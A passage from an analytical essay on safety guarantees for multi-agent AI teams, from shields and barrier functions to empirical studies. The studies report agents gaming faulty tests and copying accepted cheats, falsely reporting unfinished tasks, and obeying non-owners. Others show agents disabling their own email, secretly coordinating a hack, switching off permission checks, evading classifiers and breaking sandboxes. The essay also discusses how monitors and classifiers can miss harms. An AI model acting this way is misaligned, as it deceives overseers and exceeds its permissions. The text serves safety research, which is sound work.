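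During training, another program tries different certified contracts and increasingly chooses those that have recently earned the most reward. If the first server needed restarts more often, for example, the program could settle on the contract that lets the first agent restart. Adalat and colleagues prove that using contracts doesn't reduce the best reward the team can safely earn if some certified contract permits an optimal safe policy, but this result assumes that the agents see the full state. Their experiments searched only contracts made of very short formulas, so the search might miss one that the team needs.

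*VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) applies similar guarantees to panels of language models, but these guarantees cover only the rules that a separate verifier can check.

### Barrier functions

Shields usually require a finite list of states. Engineers who control robots with continuous positions and speeds often use a barrier function instead. This is a function $b$ that is zero or more in safe states and negative in bad ones. The controller may take an action only if the next state $s'$ satisfies

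$$b(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $b$ starts at zero or more, it can never become negative, so the system stays safe for as long as the controller can find such an action.

Suppose two slow robots must stay at least 1 metre apart, and $b$ is the distance between them minus 1. If they are 3 metres apart and $\alpha = 0.5$, the distance may shrink by at most 1 metre in the next step. The robots can divide this allowance in advance, so that each moves at most half a metre towards the other. This is again a safe split, and each robot depends on the other to respect it. For robots that need several metres to brake, $b$ must also account for their speeds, or they may reach a state where no action is permitted.

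Designers can also train a neural network to act as the barrier function. Brorholt and colleagues point out that training that only encourages the network to satisfy the inequality does not guarantee safety. Someone must still prove that the inequality holds in every state the robots can reach.

### What must be true of the team and the model

Every kind of shield needs certain information while the team runs and assumes certain things about teammates:

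| Kind of shield | Information needed at every step | Assumption about teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Central | The safety-relevant state and all proposed actions | They carry out the corrected actions |
| Factored | The same, for each region and its borders | They carry out the corrected actions, and stay where they are if a shield refuses a crossing |
| Local, shared information | The same safety information for every agent | They use local shields from the same set |
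| Local, different observations | The agent's own observations | They use local shields from the same set |
| Local, with memory of the run | The agent's own observations since the start | They use local shields from the same set and start together |
| Ordered promises | The agent's own observations | The teammates it relies on keep their promises |
| Contracts | The current contract, and enough information to work out the agent's own permitted actions | They follow the same contract and change it only between runs |

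The agents can follow any policies, but their filters must be compatible. One set of filters can give the first agent priority, and another can give it to the second agent. Each set is safe by itself, but if the first server's filter comes from the first set and the second server's filter comes from the second, both agents may restart at once.

The model must also include everything that can happen in the real system. Melcer and colleagues state this condition with a function $f$ that assigns a model state to each real state:

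$$\Pr(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; f(s') \in \delta(f(s),a).$$

Every real transition must have a counterpart in the model. The same applies to starting states, observations and bad states.

The model may include transitions that cannot really happen. In Flashlight, the shield's model leaves out the battery and assumes that switching on the light may fail at any time. This makes the model smaller and keeps the guarantee, although the shield may forbid safe actions. Leaving out a real transition is much more serious, because the shield may then permit an action that leads to a bad state. This is easy to do by accident. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with subtle but serious bugs before they had accurate ones for their 2022 experiments, which involved only two agents moving on a grid.

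## Teams of language-model agents

Yang and Yoshida's agents moved on grids of at most 16 squares, so a designer could write down every position and every move. Many AI teams now in use consist of language models that write code, message each other and run commands on computers. The argument's first premise, that such teams are Dec-POMDPs, describes well how these agents receive information and act. However, methods that prove a team safe need a reliable model of the agents' surroundings, and nobody has one for these teams.

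### Matching the parts

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, study groups of language models that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. Their formal description of such a group comes close to a Dec-POMDP. Write $y_i^t$ for what agent $i$ outputs at step $t$, and $n_i^t$ for the messages it receives. Then

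$$y_i^t = m_i(c_i^{t-1}), \qquad c_i^{t-1} = \{(y_i^1,n_i^1),\dots,(y_i^{t-1},n_i^{t-1})\},$$

where $m_i$ is the agent's model and $c_i$ is its context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The context is a local history, because it contains everything the agent has received and done so far. Each output divides into messages to teammates and other actions, such as a web search or a change to a file.

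| Part of a Dec-POMDP | Counterpart in a team of language models |
|---|---|
| Agent | One running copy of a model, with a prompt that describes its role |
| Local history | The context |
| Local policy | The model and its prompt, which together turn a context into probabilities for the next output |
| Action | A message, a command or a change to a file |
| Observation | A teammate's message, the result of a command or the contents of a file |
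| State | The files, databases, accounts and people that the team can affect |
| Shared reward | The score for the finished task |
| Horizon | A limit on turns, text or time |

If two language models ran the two servers, each model's context would contain readings from one server, and a restart would be a command the model issues. A message in a shared chat would be an action for the sender and an observation for the reader, like the mark on the blackboard. Shen and colleagues measure usefulness and misalignment with separate functions, much as the server example keeps outages out of the reward.

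Contexts have a maximum length, so many agent programs compress old material. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) used OpenClaw, an open-source program that prompts an agent to save important information to files before it compresses the context. The agents could also edit the files containing their operating instructions. If the modeller counts these files as memory and limits their size, each agent is still a finite-state controller, though it rewrites much of its own memory.

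That classification has little practical use here, as with Hosseini and colleagues' networks. A context of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{500{,}000}$ possible contents.

### What nobody can write down

Bernstein and colleagues' planning problem takes as input a table of what every joint action does in every state. Nobody has such a table for commands on a working computer network. Shen and colleagues avoid the need for one by treating the team as a system that receives a task and returns outputs, without feedback from its environment. This suits a team that writes a report, but it would not suit the two servers, where the danger comes from the combined effect of two simultaneous commands.

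The set of possible states can also grow, because each program an agent adds or account it creates makes new states possible. Shapira and colleagues' agents sometimes installed software and wrote small programs to get past obstacles, and one set up an email service after hours of attempts. A modeller can group many real states into one, but Melcer and colleagues' condition still requires every real transition to have a counterpart in the model.

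Bad states are hard to specify when harm depends on the meaning of a text. Applying the rule "never propose predatory lending" requires a judgement about each proposal, unlike "never restart both servers at once", which concerns only two commands. Shen and colleagues used a language model to rate proposals against eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. On 74 proposals, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of crowdworkers, where 1 would mean the same order. That agreement is close enough for comparing average ratings, but too weak for defining which states a shield should forbid.

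Finally, the agents may not pursue the shared goal. This matters less for checking policies than for planning them. A local policy can be any rule, so a checker could still examine the policy of an agent that ignores the team's score. A planner, however, needs agents that carry out the policies it chooses. If the agents serve owners with different aims, the problem is a partially observable stochastic game instead of a Dec-POMDP.

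These gaps do not make planning easier. A developer could give language models the tiling task, and an unknown transition function would only make it harder. But the guarantees from shields and exact checks depend on a known model, which is missing here. The first premise therefore supports the hardness results better than it supports the remedies. The premise also can't be used to estimate how often a particular team does harm, which requires experiments.

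### Better business, worse ethics

Shen and colleagues compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these scenarios on enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents, which reviewed each other's work.

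One client, a bank, wanted to increase its lending profits by 25%. In its request, the bank mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who extended their loans and paid late fees. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target these customers and proposed products that would improve their finances. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, offering them automatic refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the plan against regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, while the single agent scored 0.1 and 1.0.

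Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but refusals explain only about 22% of the gap between single agents and teams. On the original seven-point ethics scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams across all proposals and 2.27 points higher after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. The crowdworkers, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

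In one programming task, the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many views. The researchers had given misinformation higher expected view counts. Single agents usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. Teams mostly used a language model without safeguards, and they recommended more misinformation.

Partial observability explains some of this. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, worked without seeing the ethical problems that others had raised. But some agents did receive emails about those problems, ignored them, and stopped writing to the senders. In one run of the news task, an agent designed an evaluation that favoured misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent did so, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. More information would not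 obviously have helped in either case. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies with different structures, sizes and contact lists, and found that these differences had little effect on the gap.

The division of work seems to matter more. Agents with broad roles tended to raise concerns, while those with narrow roles left out any constraint that their instructions did not mention. The researchers also gave the single agent a list of roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them, so naming the roles was not enough to produce the gap between it and the team. The gap appeared when each role had its own context and task. A team also revises a proposal more often, which may contribute. A more direct test would keep the separate jobs but give every agent the full request and all the emails.

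The choice of model also made a large difference. Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table shows the average team score minus the average single-agent score.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |
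| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |

In the sepsis task, the agents had to decide which patients to treat on a limited budget, and the ethics score fell with every missed case. The ethics gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared there and in the consultancy, even though the work was divided as before. In the news task, ethics scores rose equally for single agents and teams, so the gap remained. Separate contexts and narrow jobs make it possible for a team to overlook a constraint, but how often this happens depends on the model and the task.

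Even a small average gap can hide rare but serious failures, which matter for a safety requirement. In two consultancy scenarios, teams running Opus 4.5 still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores. Results also varied between models from different developers. Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to Opus 4.1's. With GPT-4.1, single agents had such low ethics scores that teams had little room to score lower. GPT-5-Mini teams often failed to send correctly formatted emails and were less effective than single agents.

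### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Warnings failed to spread in the consultancy. Vaid (2026) studied how bad behaviour spreads in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. The agent could therefore solve the problem honestly and fail that test, report the fault, or cheat.

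Teams shared a file that contained each member's previous code, with a label of "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests. When agents running gpt-5.6-luna saw only honest work in this file, 4% cheated. When they saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three models, with 78 agents in each condition:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
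|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna is probably due to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, although they had seen no cheating. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they had an empty file and the instructions left out the sentence.

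The models' responses to certain local histories explain these results, not partial observability or divided roles. All the agents had the same job and could see the problem, the rule and the faulty test, and those that could see more of their teammates' work cheated more. Sharing observations makes planning easier, but agents that have learned to imitate accepted work can misuse the same information.

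Two experiments show how an agent's history affects cheating. In the first, agents solved one problem and then moved to a new one with an empty record. On the new problem, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat while solving the first, compared with 32% if the first record had also been empty. In the second, a fresh copy of the same model took over for the new problem with only the first agent's notes, and the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the 38-point gap in the first experiment therefore came from what remained in the agent's context.

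Blocking a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before a cheat had been accepted. When an unlabelled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record had no label.

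To study larger teams, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings, that share was 12% at the end. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

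Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently from the other models. All 84 of its agents reported the faulty test, even though they could see a cheat that had been accepted. This is a strong result, but by the 3/n rule, 84 clean sessions show only that the rate of cheating is below about 3.5%, assuming the sessions are independent. They may not be, because conditions of this size usually used 14 problems with six agents each. Vaid also notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

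All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results therefore do not show how often cheating starts in working teams. But they show why testing agents one at a time is not enough, because an agent that passes 300 tests alone has not been tested on a history that contains a teammate's accepted cheat.

### Agents with different owners or instructions

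Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on two chat servers for two weeks. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and command-line access. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and passed unsafe practices to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent was asked to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting the message containing it. The agent disabled its own email program instead, and did not reliably check that the information was gone. Other attacks failed, including one in which an agent refused to help send emails under a false name.

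Partial observability explains some of these failures. An agent sees a displayed name but not who is typing, so a person can pose as its owner. Partial observability does not explain a false report about a task whose result the agent could have checked. Divided roles explain little, because the agents assisted different people and did not work as one organised team. The two models ran on separate servers with different participants, so the study cannot show which was safer. It also gives no failure rates. The study is useful for its examples, because one real failure is enough to disprove a claim that such a failure cannot happen.

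According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer, but less well with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear rank. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an experiment in which researchers placed three Claude agents in one software project with incompatible instructions and didn't tell them about each other. The researchers found that such arrangements can lead to sabotage. The incompatible instructions break the assumption of a shared reward, and because the agents don't know about each other, one that finds its work reversed may not be able to tell whether another agent or a fault is responsible.

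*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the same research, describes a more direct test of separated information, in which groups had trouble combining facts that different members held. Their best accuracy was about 85%, lower than a single agent could achieve with all the facts. The groups could have avoided this loss by pooling everything correctly. Making the agents more sceptical led them to suppress correct objections, while keeping them open made them easier to manipulate.

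A model of a team of agents can also be wrong about which agents are isolated from each other. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. Any model that treated those agents as isolated would have been wrong about what each one could see.

### What Anthropic claims for a team of 1,000

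Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The developers gave the team 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof, but did not direct the work. Martin concludes that such teams can achieve ambitious goals "within carefully designed safety boundaries". The claim concerns one experiment, which Martin calls a toy, and is not a guarantee for teams in general.

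Three controls supported the claim. Each agent worked on a separate virtual machine without internet access, and a gateway passed its requests to a shared database and code store. A classifier examined every command and file change before it took effect. A second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Martin adds that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team.

The isolation makes safety easier to establish because it prevents the agents from affecting most of the outside world, as long as the gateway and the virtual machines work as intended. The classifier resembles a shield, but a shield's guarantee requires a set of safe actions computed from a model, which Martin does not describe. A classifier that judged each command separately could also approve two restarts that are safe alone but harmful together. The later review might detect the combination, but only after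 the restarts had caused an outage.

The task was unusually well suited to a team. A computer checked every step of the proof, so the agents could not get work accepted through a faulty example test like Vaid's. The work also divided into many parts. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compared 180 arrangements of agents and found that coordination greatly improved performance on tasks with parallel parts but reduced it on sequential ones. For a sequential task, a developer may be able to use a single agent and avoid the risks of a team without losing performance.

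Controls of this kind protect a team only if every member remains subject to them. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model started helper agents with their permission checks switched off or worked around safety classifiers. Together, these behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions (single responses by the model), and Anthropic says they were aimed at finishing the user's task. If 1,000 agents each produced 1,000 completions, a rate just below 0.01% would mean almost 100 cases in the resulting million.

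### Agents that suspect a test

Much of the evidence for these claims comes from tests, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine it. The model could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

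At the rate found for one agent, if twenty agents each faced such a scenario and acted independently, there would be about a 47% chance that at least one would use something from outside. The true figure for a team could be much lower in ordinary work, where agents can finish their tasks without breaking out. It could be higher if the agents copied each other, as in Vaid's experiments.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, said they suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledges this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic therefore also uses other evidence, including reviews of internal transcripts and research into the models'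 internal workings.

In a Dec-POMDP, a clue that reveals a test is an observation, and an agent's local policy may choose different actions depending on whether its history contains that clue. If every test contains the clue, the 3/n bound limits the failure rate only for histories that contain it. Even a million test runs without a failure would then not limit the failure rate in real use if the agents behaved differently when they recognised a test. However, an agent that suspects it is being tested may still behave equally well in both settings.

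Convincing tests are harder to build for teams than for single agents. A tester has to simulate teammates, users and outside services as well as the task, and a clue in any of them that the situation is a test could reach the whole team through a message or a shared file. A proof that covered every possible history would hold whether or not the agents suspected a test, but Hosseini and colleagues checked only very small teams of neural agents.
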